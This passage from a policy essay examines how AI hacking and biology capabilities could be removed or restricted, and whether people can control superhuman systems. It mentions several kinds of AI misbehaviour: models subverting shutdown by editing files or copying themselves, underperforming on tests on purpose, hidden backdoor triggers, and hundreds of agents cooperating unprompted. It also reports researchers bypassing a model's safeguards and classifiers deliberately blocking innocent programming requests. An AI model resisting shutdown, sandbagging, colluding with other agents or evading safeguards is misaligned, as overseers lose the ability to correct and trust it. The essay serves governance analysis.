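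*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules. One model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. A developer could give a hospital laboratory the virology module and leave out the one on nuclear physics, without training a separate model for each customer. The removed knowledge was about as hard to restore as it was after filtering, although Roland and colleagues tested this only against an attacker with few resources.

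Separating knowledge in this way seems to be much harder once a model has been trained. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), researchers moved hazardous biology knowledge into removable parts of an existing model and then cut those parts out. Knowledge worth 30.5 to 36.6 points on WMDP-Bio remained in the model, and removing it took a further clean-up.

### Can a filter remove a skill?

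Most of these experiments removed knowledge of a subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works in these cases because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. A model whose training data never mentioned which mutations help a virus spread is unlikely to identify them correctly.

Finding software flaws is different because a model can learn to do it from ordinary code. It has to work out what a program does and notice where that differs from what the programmer intended. Textbooks describe the common mistakes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, so that programmers can avoid them. A filter also couldn't have hidden the new flaws that GPT-6 Astra found, because nobody had described them yet.

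Filtering out accounts of past break-ins might still make a model worse at turning a flaw into a working attack, even if it could still find the flaw. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this. Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module comes close, but they trained it on research papers and measured how well the model predicted the text of similar papers. A model could do badly at that and still be good at finding flaws. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep the skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives coding as an example of an ability that is very valuable to honest customers and also useful for attacks.

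A model can also look up facts that a filter removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model with a search engine could recover much of the missing knowledge. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood all the attacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is that easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. This is less reassuring when the model is highly capable, because it could find a hundred scattered papers and explain how they fit together.

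A stronger model might also work out missing facts from related ones. Maiwald and colleagues found little sign of this, since their models needed data from a virus family to predict its proteins well. But those models were small and didn't reason, so the result is weak evidence about a frontier model that can spend hours on a problem.

### Refusal and restricted release

Developers teach a model to refuse by rewarding it during training for declining certain requests. The knowledge stays in the model's weights, and users may be able to get at it with an unusual prompt, known as a jailbreak. Many developers therefore add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

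Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with individual words filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Some researchers had worried that filtering would interfere with refusal, because a model that knew nothing about a subject might not recognise a dangerous question. The finding suggests that a developer may not have to choose between filtering and refusal training.

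Anthropic has controlled its models' strongest hacking abilities by restricting who can use them. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing, to give them time to strengthen their defences. On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Trusted Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and the public got Fable 5, which has many more. OpenAI divided access to Astra in a similar way in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

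Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking skills. On 12 June, three days after the release, the American government stopped trusting those safeguards, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

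According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do the same, so the researchers hadn't reached the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. The government's side is less clear, but News Anyway quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to "diversion risks", an export-control term for the risk of goods reaching people who shouldn't have them.

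The suspension concerned the model's capabilities, but the government acted because it doubted the safeguards around them. If Anthropic's tests were right, the government withdrew a product worldwide over abilities that cheaper products already had. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, though it says government researchers who tested the safeguards also thought them extremely strong.

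Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, because it would rather frustrate some programmers than miss an attacker. Anthropic still thinks that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

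### When anyone can download the model

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer check who uses it, cut off someone who misuses it, or fix a safeguard in other people's copies. Classifiers are separate programs, so anyone running the model can leave them out.

Refusal training remains in a model after download, but a user who wants to remove it can do so quickly. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Unlearning is also fragile, since users can retrain an open model as much as they like. Filtering the training data lasts longest because the model never learned the dangerous knowledge, which makes it the most useful of the four methods for open-weight models. Its protection depends mainly on how hard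 the missing text is to get. Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to the most dangerous data as well, which would be harder for data that is already public.

With removable modules, a developer could delete the virology module, publish the rest of the model and keep the complete version for approved laboratories. The public would still get the benefits of open weights, such as running a model privately or adapting it to a language that large companies neglect.

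### Tiers of access

Toh and Jain think that access should narrow as capability and risk increase. They propose three tiers:

| Tier | Who gets access | Can the weights be public? |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | Yes |
| AI for Exploration | Researchers and businesses, with more identity checks and monitoring for stronger systems | Sometimes |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | Vetted organisations, which must accept a full record of their use | No |

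A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and safety record (S). The highest rating determines the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a company offers a tutoring program with modest abilities, but lets it work for days and take actions online without asking anyone. Its purpose puts it in tier 1, its capability in tier 2 and its autonomy in tier 3. The highest tier applies, so only vetted organisations could use the program. This rule stops a company from offsetting a dangerous feature with several harmless ones. Toh and Jain also want a ceiling on capability above the third tier. They don't give numerical boundaries between the tiers, so the regulator would have to set them, which would be difficult because a model's capabilities are hard to measure.

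One objection to tiers is that they give more power to the people admitted to the top one. A large bank could use the best model to protect itself, while the volunteers who maintain the software the bank depends on might not get access. Companies with access could also use the model's other abilities to outcompete those without it. Toh and Jain accept that restricting frontier AI concentrates capability in fewer hands. They would make the middle tier broad and let vetted researchers and auditors into the top one, but they acknowledge that this would only reduce the problem.

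In June, nationality decided who regained access to Mythos 5 first. On 26 June the US government approved the model's return to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating over its other partners, including foreign ones. A hospital in Canada has as much need to find flaws in its software as a hospital in Ohio. At the time, the government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the Defense Department's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. Toh and Jain propose that independent evaluators define the access tiers, which should make it harder for a government to use admission as leverage against a company.

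A time limit on exclusive access would also help, because a head start for defenders, which Project Glasswing was meant to provide, is easier to justify than permanent privilege. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models match the best closed ones after six to twelve months. If that still holds, exclusive access will often end within about a year anyway, and defenders have roughly that long to repair their systems.

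### What could an agency order a developer to remove?

An agency could reasonably require developers to remove narrow abilities that depend on specialised facts, such as how to alter a particular virus. The best approach is to set rules for training data, because filtering the data before training works better than unlearning afterwards. The agency should also ask for more than a low test score, such as evidence of how much retraining it takes to bring the ability back, since knowledge that returns almost at once was probably only hidden.

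Neither of Sanders and Casar's examples fits this description. The ability to carry out cyberattacks depends largely on general programming skill, so a developer could probably remove it only by making the model a much worse programmer. Whether an attack is authorized depends on facts outside the model. An agency could require access limits and safeguards for such a model, but it couldn't honestly certify that the ability was gone.

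A model can sometimes subvert a shutdown command just by editing a file or copying a program to another computer. Any model that can manage a company's servers needs to be able to do both. The danger comes mostly from a model's propensity to use these skills against its operator. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering doesn't work on propensities, because a model can show them without any precise knowledge. The agency would have to supervise how developers train their models to behave and whether they keep the off switch out of the models' reach.

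General reasoning can't be removed this way, because a model uses it for nearly everything it does. A developer ordered to remove it could comply only by building a weaker model, which is what a capability ceiling would require.

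## Can people control systems more capable than themselves, and what follows for governance?

Anyone who wants a highly capable model has to control it without removing its general reasoning. Some writers think this will be impossible once a model is more intelligent than the people in charge of it. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, able only to send messages to captors who think a million times more slowly. While a captor spends ten seconds reading one message, the prisoner has almost four months to plan the next. Vinge thought the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also led to freedom.

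The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) draws on arguments from several fields and concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

Vinge's prisoner escapes only because the captors act on the prisoner's advice. Captors who ignored all of it would be safe, but they would gain nothing from the prisoner's intelligence. Kurzweil's claim is too strong, because many prisoners are cleverer than their guards and still serve their full sentences. Intelligence helps a prisoner choose well among the available actions, but in a good prison none of those actions leads to escape. Whether a controller can keep control therefore depends partly on how many different actions each side can take.

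### Requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby studied this question in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a book about control in machines and living things. Suppose a region has six poisons, each causing a different illness, and the local hospital stocks three antidotes, each for a different poison. Better doctors would choose the right antidote more often, but people who swallow the other three poisons would still fall ill.

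Ashby called the general rule the law of requisite variety. Let D be the number of possible disturbances and R the number of responses a regulator can make. If any single response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, no strategy can reduce the number of possible outcomes below D / R, because each response can turn only one disturbance into the desired outcome. For the hospital the minimum is 6 / 3 = 2, but it has four possible outcomes: recovery and three illnesses. To guarantee recovery, it needs at least six antidotes.

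A more capable AI system can cause more kinds of disturbance, so the people controlling it need more kinds of response. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents posted an average of more than 11,000 messages and files a day on their message board, and no ordinary team could have read them all and chosen a response to each.

But one response can sometimes deal with many disturbances, and then Ashby's condition doesn't hold. Activated charcoal binds many different poisons in the stomach, and switching off a computer stops every program on it, including ones the operator doesn't know about. In early July, OpenAI's responders cut off the agents' route to the internet without having to understand what each agent was doing. Such a blunt response also stops useful work, which gives people a reason to turn the system back on, as OpenAI soon did with its cyber evaluations.

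A regulator can also reduce the number of disturbances. The hospital could campaign to keep three of the poisons out of the region, and a developer could keep a system off the internet. So Ashby's law doesn't support Kurzweil's "always", but it does mean that controllers who let a system do more must either find more responses or rely on a few that work against nearly everything.

### The proof about all programs

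Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, tried to prove mathematically that complete control is impossible. They started from Turing's result that no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Their proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose someone has written a procedure, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and any input D. It always finishes, and it correctly answers whether running R on D would harm people.
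2. Take any program T and input I. T runs inside a computer with no connection to the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone. Nobody needs to know whether it will ever stop.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, carries out an action that harms people.
4. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and never harms anyone if T runs forever.
5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. If the answer is yes, T stops. If the answer is no, T runs forever.
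6. T and I could have been anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem for every program. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Suppose a program tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the valves of a chlorine tank if it finds an exception. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. A checker that could correctly determine whether this program is safe would therefore settle a problem that mathematicians have worked on for almost three centuries.

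Alfonseca and colleagues apply the proof to superintelligence by further assuming that the machine can run any program that any computer can run and that it has at least one harmful action available. They conclude that no single procedure can contain every such machine, and that in practice people would have to accept some chance of error, however small, when deciding whether a machine is harmful.

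The proof doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent, so it applies equally to a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use phones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligent machine, but this doubt comes from their view of such machines, not from the theorem. According to Yuan (2021), Alfonseca accepted that artificial general intelligence might never arrive, in which case he thought the theorem would become "just a theoretical exercise".

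### What a regulator can still do

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that nobody needs to judge every possible program. It compares the theorem to a similar result about mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers also routinely predict what a particular program will do, especially if they wrote it to be easy to check.

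Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, which is why they assumed that a superintelligent machine could run any program. CSER replies that designers could build an AI system that didn't run arbitrary programs. That is true, but today's coding agents routinely write and run new programs, and customers pay for this. A system that couldn't do it would be easier to check but much less useful.

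A time limit also helps. The Goldbach program is hard to judge because it might search forever, but if a regulator only needs to know whether it will open the valves within an hour, a tester can disconnect the valves and run the program for an hour. This works less well for a system that responds to people and events, because the tester would have to reproduce the ones it will encounter.

More important for the law, the theorem rules out only a procedure that gets every case right. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a machine when there is reason to expect harm and allowing it to act otherwise. A regulator doesn't have to promise to allow every safe machine. It can require each applicant to submit a proof of safety and refuse every system that comes without one. If the definition of harm and the rules of proof are sound, this regulator never approves a dangerous system,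 but it refuses safe ones that nobody can prove safe. The Goldbach program may well be one of them. Someone who feared a catastrophe would prefer these mistaken refusals to mistaken approvals.

A practical question is how many useful systems such a regulator would refuse. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, are fairly hopeful. They accept that no method can check an arbitrary AI system, and recommend that developers build systems from parts already proved safe. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always stops, and a checker could in principle try every possible input and look at the result. But a question of 100 characters takes up 800 bits, so there are 2^800 possible questions, a 241-digit number that is far too large for any computer to get through.

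Melo and colleagues therefore suggest having a second program, the judge, check each answer as it appears. If the judge rejects an answer, the system gives a harmless stock answer instead. The system is only as good as the judge, however, and they say that writing the judge would be the main difficulty.

Agents bring back the problem of stopping, because an agent runs the same network repeatedly until it finishes a job. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), proposes making the agent stop after a set number of steps, in one of a small number of final states. It suggests about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to study each one. It acknowledges that penalising a system for running too long would reduce what it can do over time, so this way of making an agent provable is partly a limit on its capability.

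In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) thinks this solution fails for any system that can rewrite itself. He accepts that someone could certify a fixed, finite system at one moment, but he proves that no general method can tell whether a safe system will still be safe after its next modification. Putting a second general AI in charge of the first doesn't help, he argues, because somebody has to check the second. Lasting certificates are possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they do.

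This proof too is about a method that works for every possible modification. A regulator could require people to examine each new version of a system before it runs, much as aviation authorities approve changes to an aircraft design. A version that nobody could prove safe wouldn't run. The developer would lose the speed of automatic self-improvement but could still improve the system in steps that people could check. Gumbau Mezquita is right that a system free to rewrite itself in any way can't be guaranteed to stay safe, but a law can forbid unrestricted self-modification.

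### Can anyone specify harm?

All these results assume that somebody has given the computer an exact definition of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out three requirements for a proof of safety in the physical world: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will keep to the specification if the world model is correct.

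For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model describes which molecule the machine produces for each instruction, the specification lists dangerous sequences, and the verifier proves that no instruction can produce any of them. Dalrymple and colleagues include such machines among the easier early applications, along with AI chips that provably have a remote off switch.

The guarantee gets weaker as the plan gets longer. If the world model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a proof about n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per step, that is 99 per cent for ten steps and 37 per cent for a thousand. An AI system that ran a company for a year would take far more than a thousand steps.

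*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. But they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't crash the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

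Biology is harder still. According to the same essay, the only precise way to learn whether a new virus would harm people is to simulate it in a complete human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the knowledge required for such proofs to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

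These objections don't apply to the DNA machine, because comparing an order with a list of known sequences doesn't require a simulated body. But a superintelligent system might design a new virus, which the list wouldn't include. The property engineers can prove is narrower than the safety people want. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this, and ask how anyone would specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, when the harm depends on who follows the advice and what happens next. Designers could substitute something easier to measure, but a capable system might satisfy that measure while still doing harm.

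Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and argues that any specification of harm must be incomplete. He proposes physical limits that hold whatever the software does. For example, a hospital pump that physically can't exceed a safe dose protects the patient from any instruction to deliver more.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about world models by arguing that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. That is a fair reason to try their approach, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. A cleverer opponent can't make a correct proof false, but it can look for places where the world differs from the model. For now, proofs can support rules about particular locks, pumps and laboratory machines, but not a certificate that a superintelligent system is harmless.

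### How weaker parties control stronger ones

Controllers don't always have to be as capable as what they control, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the two primes that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 does. Formal proofs are similar, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code, written by people, are enough to check one. A regulator could let a superhuman system write a proof too long for anyone to read, and would need to understand only the checking program and what the proof claimed.

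This is a good answer to Kurzweil, but it works only where success has a clear test. A minister who asks a superintelligent system for a thirty-year economic plan has no such test. Bad intentions can also be easier to hide than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that someone could plant a secret trigger in a model so well that finding it without already knowing it would be as hard as breaking strong encryption.

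Institutions are a more encouraging example, since they let people control experts whose work they couldn't do themselves. A hospital board with no surgeons on it can compare death rates, ask surgeons elsewhere for a second opinion, and dismiss a surgeon who keeps making mistakes. A small public agency can inspect a bank that employs far more financial experts than it does, and a court can fine the bank. This control is incomplete, however. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its executives had hidden debts in complicated partnerships and its outside auditors had approved the accounts.

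Yuan reports that Alfonseca asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Societies manage without such control, but they rely on facts about people that might not be true of AI systems. Surgeons understand each other's work because their abilities are similar, but no person could give a second opinion on a system that surpassed every person. Another AI system could, though it might share the first one's faults or cooperate with it. Bankers fear prison and want to keep their friends, and someone in a dishonest firm may talk to the police. A hospital also survives a surgeon's fatal mistake and can learn from it.

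These differences matter more as the gap in ability grows. The comparison with institutions is a good guide to a system that is somewhat better than people at programming, whose work other programmers can still follow, but a poor guide to one like Vinge's prisoner. Nobody has measured the level of ability at which the comparison stops being useful, so a legislature that wanted to set a ceiling just below that level would be guessing.

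### From limited control to policy

Yampolskiy claims that people can't *fully* control advanced AI. Societies permit many things they don't fully control, including cars and aircraft, so this claim alone doesn't justify a ban. Supporters of a ban also need a premise about how much harm a failure could do and whether anyone could recover from it.

Stix and colleagues divide losses of control into three degrees. A deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, a bounded loss does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and a strict loss is permanent and ends in human extinction. They use economic damage as a rough measure and set the upper limit of a deviation at the point where the American government begins to treat an event as a national one. By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face was probably a deviation. A government that expects only deviations can let companies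 learn from accidents, but that approach would not work for a strict loss because no one would survive to apply the lessons.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a strict loss of control, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they call for an international ban. They think control is possible in principle but that current methods can't achieve it. Yampolskiy argues that no method can. Both views support a ban today, but Yudkowsky and Soares's view would allow it to end if a reliable method were found, while Yampolskiy's would make it permanent.

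The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, takes up the call and urges Britain to lead negotiations. Hunt cites warnings from the AI Security Institute and the head of MI5 about loss of control, and points out that countries agreed to ban chemical weapons.

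Whether the prohibition could end depends largely on what would count as consensus. If it means a proof that no superintelligent system could do harm, Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem suggests that consensus will never come and the temporary prohibition will become permanent. If it means roughly the confidence engineers have in a new aircraft, researchers might reach it. But engineers get much of that confidence from test flights, and under the prohibition nobody could build a superintelligent system to test. Scientists would have to argue from theory and from weaker systems, which might behave differently. The Statement also doesn't say who would announce a consensus or how many dissenters could block it.

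Requiring a safety case allows development to continue under conditions. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that a developer should present a safety case before training continues. Dalrymple and colleagues had argued in 2024 that once a system passes certain thresholds of risk or capability, its developer should have to show that it is safe. They want positive evidence of safety because users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had tested it for months. They cite bridge building as an encouraging precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent a decade.

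For a long training run, the developer could stop at fixed points, test the unfinished model, and make a safety case for the next stage. If the model was better at hacking than the safety case had predicted, training would stop until someone understood why. The developer would have spent less money by the time the regulator said no than if the regulator judged only the finished model. This approach assumes that abilities grow smoothly enough for one stage to predict the next. A model that suddenly gained a dangerous ability could have it for weeks before the next stop.

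Some researchers accept that control will always be incomplete and plan for failures. Stix and colleagues expect that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability, resources and permission to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. They think even well-aligned systems might occasionally malfunction, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger. They want governments to prevent disaster indefinitely by monitoring AI systems closely, limiting what they can do, and preparing emergency plans that officials can carry out quickly.

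*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems by Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. According to PsyPost's *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help solve the AI alignment*, Hector Zenil and his fellow researchers therefore propose making AI safer through a population of competing agents that disagree with each other, so that none becomes dominant. Rival companies and branches of government restrain each other in a similar way. The approach could fail if the agents found it useful to cooperate, as about 700 of OpenAI's agents did in July without anyone telling them to. Even if the agents did keep each other in check, people might have little say in the outcome.

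Resilience helps against deviations and bounded losses, whichever of these arguments is right. For example, hospitals need backups when a cyberattack takes down their computers, whether a criminal or an AI agent launched it. But resilience offers nothing after a strict loss, so people who think one is likely won't accept resilience as a substitute for a ban.

### Acting early, and judging what nobody understands

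If people might be unable to correct an AI system once it exists, the law has to act mainly before it is built. A developer needs chips, electricity, money and staff to train a system, and a government can deny any of these without having to outwit a more capable system. In Ashby's terms, the government has very little variety to deal with at this stage, because a system that hasn't been trained can't do anything unexpected. After training, the controllers may face copies of the system in several countries and plans they can't understand. Liability and criminal law apply after the harm, so they are least useful against a system people can't correct, which is the case that worries supporters of a ban.

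Hunt gives Britain's standards for in vitro fertilisation as an example of regulating a technology before it has fully arrived. It is an odd example, since the first baby conceived this way was born in 1978 and Parliament didn't pass the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act until 1990. But the Act's ban on keeping a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days fits his argument well, because no laboratory could come close to that limit at the time. In 2016 two teams of researchers kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and then stopped. A limit on capability set in advance can therefore work, at least where inspectors can check compliance by counting days.

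Alfonseca and colleagues suggest that people may not even know when superintelligence has arrived. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, which extends Turing's result about whether programs stop to any property of what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Superintelligence is such a property, so no procedure can identify it correctly in every program. A regulator could still learn a lot about one particular system by testing it. But a system that could outwit its controllers might also do badly in a test on purpose, and then the regulator would learn very little from the result.

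A regulator who has to judge a safety case faces the same difficulty. Suppose a company submits 2,000 pages arguing that its next model will obey people even though it will outperform them at almost everything. If the argument depends on how the model reasons, and nobody at the agency can follow that reasoning, the agency can't tell whether the case is sound or only persuasive. It could hire experts from the company, but they might be no better able to judge. It could ask another AI system for help, but it would first need a reason to trust that system. People who are more pessimistic about controlling superior systems should therefore expect less from official approval of one.

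A regulator doesn't need to understand a system to refuse it, so a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer partly solves this problem. Refusing would still be hard. The developer may have spent billions of dollars, its rivals may be waiting, and its experts will know more than the agency's. American courts can also overturn agency decisions that lack adequate reasons. To let the agency refuse, a legislature would have to write into the law that a developer's failure to explain its system is reason enough.

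Regulators need less understanding of AI systems to enforce a ban, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, as MIRI's draft agreement would have them do. Inspectors need to be good at finding data centres, but they don't have to follow the reasoning of a system more capable than they are. However, a ban that relied on counting chips would also stop some systems that people could have controlled.

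## Does regulating capability defeat its own purpose?

A ban that stops controllable AI systems along with dangerous ones is wasteful, but it may still prevent a disaster. Some critics of capability limits make the more serious claim that the limits would make a disaster more likely. Suppose the chance of a disaster over the next decade is 10 per cent without any new law, and a proposed law would cut it to 5 per cent. The law might delay new medicines, and parliaments might refuse to pass it or soon repeal it. Those are reasons to object to the law, but it would defeat its own purpose only if it raised the chance above 10 per cent. Nobody can measure these percentages, but critics often treat evidence that a law would have harmful side effects or be unpopular as proof that it would backfire.

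### Development moves elsewhere

Koonin doubts that inspectors could verify limits on AI, and he also argues that governments wouldn't want to keep them. He thinks countries honour agreements only as long as they lose little by doing so. He gives the example of the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris agreements on greenhouse gases, which all fell far short of their goals because the costs of cutting emissions fall immediately on particular industries, while the benefits come slowly and go to everyone. He expects AI to be harder still, since a country that holds back would lose military power as well as money. Democracies would comply openly, but a government with secret research programmes could treat compliance as optional, so the treaty would restrain only the countries Koonin worries about least.

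He adds that an AI company that disliked its supervisors could move abroad or publish its models, whereas supervisors have power over a bank because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. This is only partly right. A frontier developer could move its staff more easily than its computing, because it would still depend on advanced chips, which the United States and its allies can restrict.

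A law that pushes development elsewhere backfires only if developers there soon reach the forbidden level of capability and are more dangerous when they do than the companies that stopped.

### How much time does a halt buy?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Suppose the companies with the best closed models stop at their present level and nobody else does. Let G be the followers' lag in months, and let s be their pace during the halt as a fraction of their normal pace. They reach the halted level after T months, where:

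T = G / s

If the followers' pace doesn't depend on the leaders, s is 1 and they arrive in four months. But followers learn from the leaders, for example through distillation. If half of the followers' progress depends on this help, s falls to 1/2 and they arrive in eight months.

Suppose the followers join the halt. Developers outside the coalition can still download the followers' latest open-weight models, so they also start four months behind. But they have far fewer chips and experienced researchers. If they work at a tenth of the followers' normal pace, they need 40 months to catch up.

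| Who keeps developing | Pace (s) | Time to reach the halted level |
|---|---|---|
| Followers, without needing the leaders | 1 | 4 months |
| Followers, after losing half their progress | 1/2 | 8 months |
| Outsiders, after the followers join the halt | 1/10 | 3 years 4 months |
| Outsiders who also struggle to get chips | 1/20 | 6 years 8 months |

The paces are illustrations, and even the four-month gap is uncertain. Epoch AI also gives the gap as 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The open-weight Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose by 3.4 points between late January and late April 2026, or about 15 points a year. At that pace, 8 points would take six to seven months. This is only a rough check, because the margins of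 error on these scores are wider than the 3.4-point rise.

The gap between open and closed models may also be larger than public benchmarks indicate. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that these benchmarks underestimate it by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

If only the leaders halt, the followers will therefore overtake them in a few months to a year or so. Whether that is worse than no halt depends on how careful the followers are and what the leaders do in the meantime. The leaders could also resume work before the followers catch up. If a company four months ahead pauses for six weeks, it still leads by about two and a half months, and it may have fixed its security during the pause.

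### Would rivals join?

The calculation supports forming a coalition, but if Koonin is right, nobody would stay in one. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, replies that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If he is right about the danger, the comparison with greenhouse gases fails, because a country that burns coal keeps the profit and shares the damage with everyone, while a country that lost control of a superintelligent system would probably be among the first victims.

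How far this helps depends on what governments believe. Suppose a government values winning the race at W, counts losing control as a loss of L, and puts the chance of losing control at p. Racing looks worthwhile if (1 − p) × W is greater than p × L, that is, if p is below W / (W + L). If the loss is nine times as large as the gain, the government will race whenever it thinks the chance of disaster is below 10 per cent. It may race even when it thinks the chance is much higher if it expects a rival to build the system anyway, since holding back would then protect nobody. A treaty needs governments that take the danger seriously and can check on each other.

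Racing to build superintelligence may also defeat its own purpose. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the two assumptions that usually motivate a race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first. If both hold, a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack before its rival wins. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would also make loss of control more likely and undermine liberal democracy.

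The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) applies similar reasoning to China. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, published, like Koonin's paper, by the Hoover Institution, he compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He fears that China, which is behind in AI and advanced chips, may act before America can use its lead. It might take control of the Taiwan Strait, and so of TSMC's chip factories, without invading. For example, it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist.

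Ferguson wants two agreements. In the first, American companies would commit to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. In the second, the United States and China would try to keep anyone else from getting models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, much as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb. He notes that the Soviet Union wouldn't discuss limits until it had caught up in missiles, but he thinks China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable.

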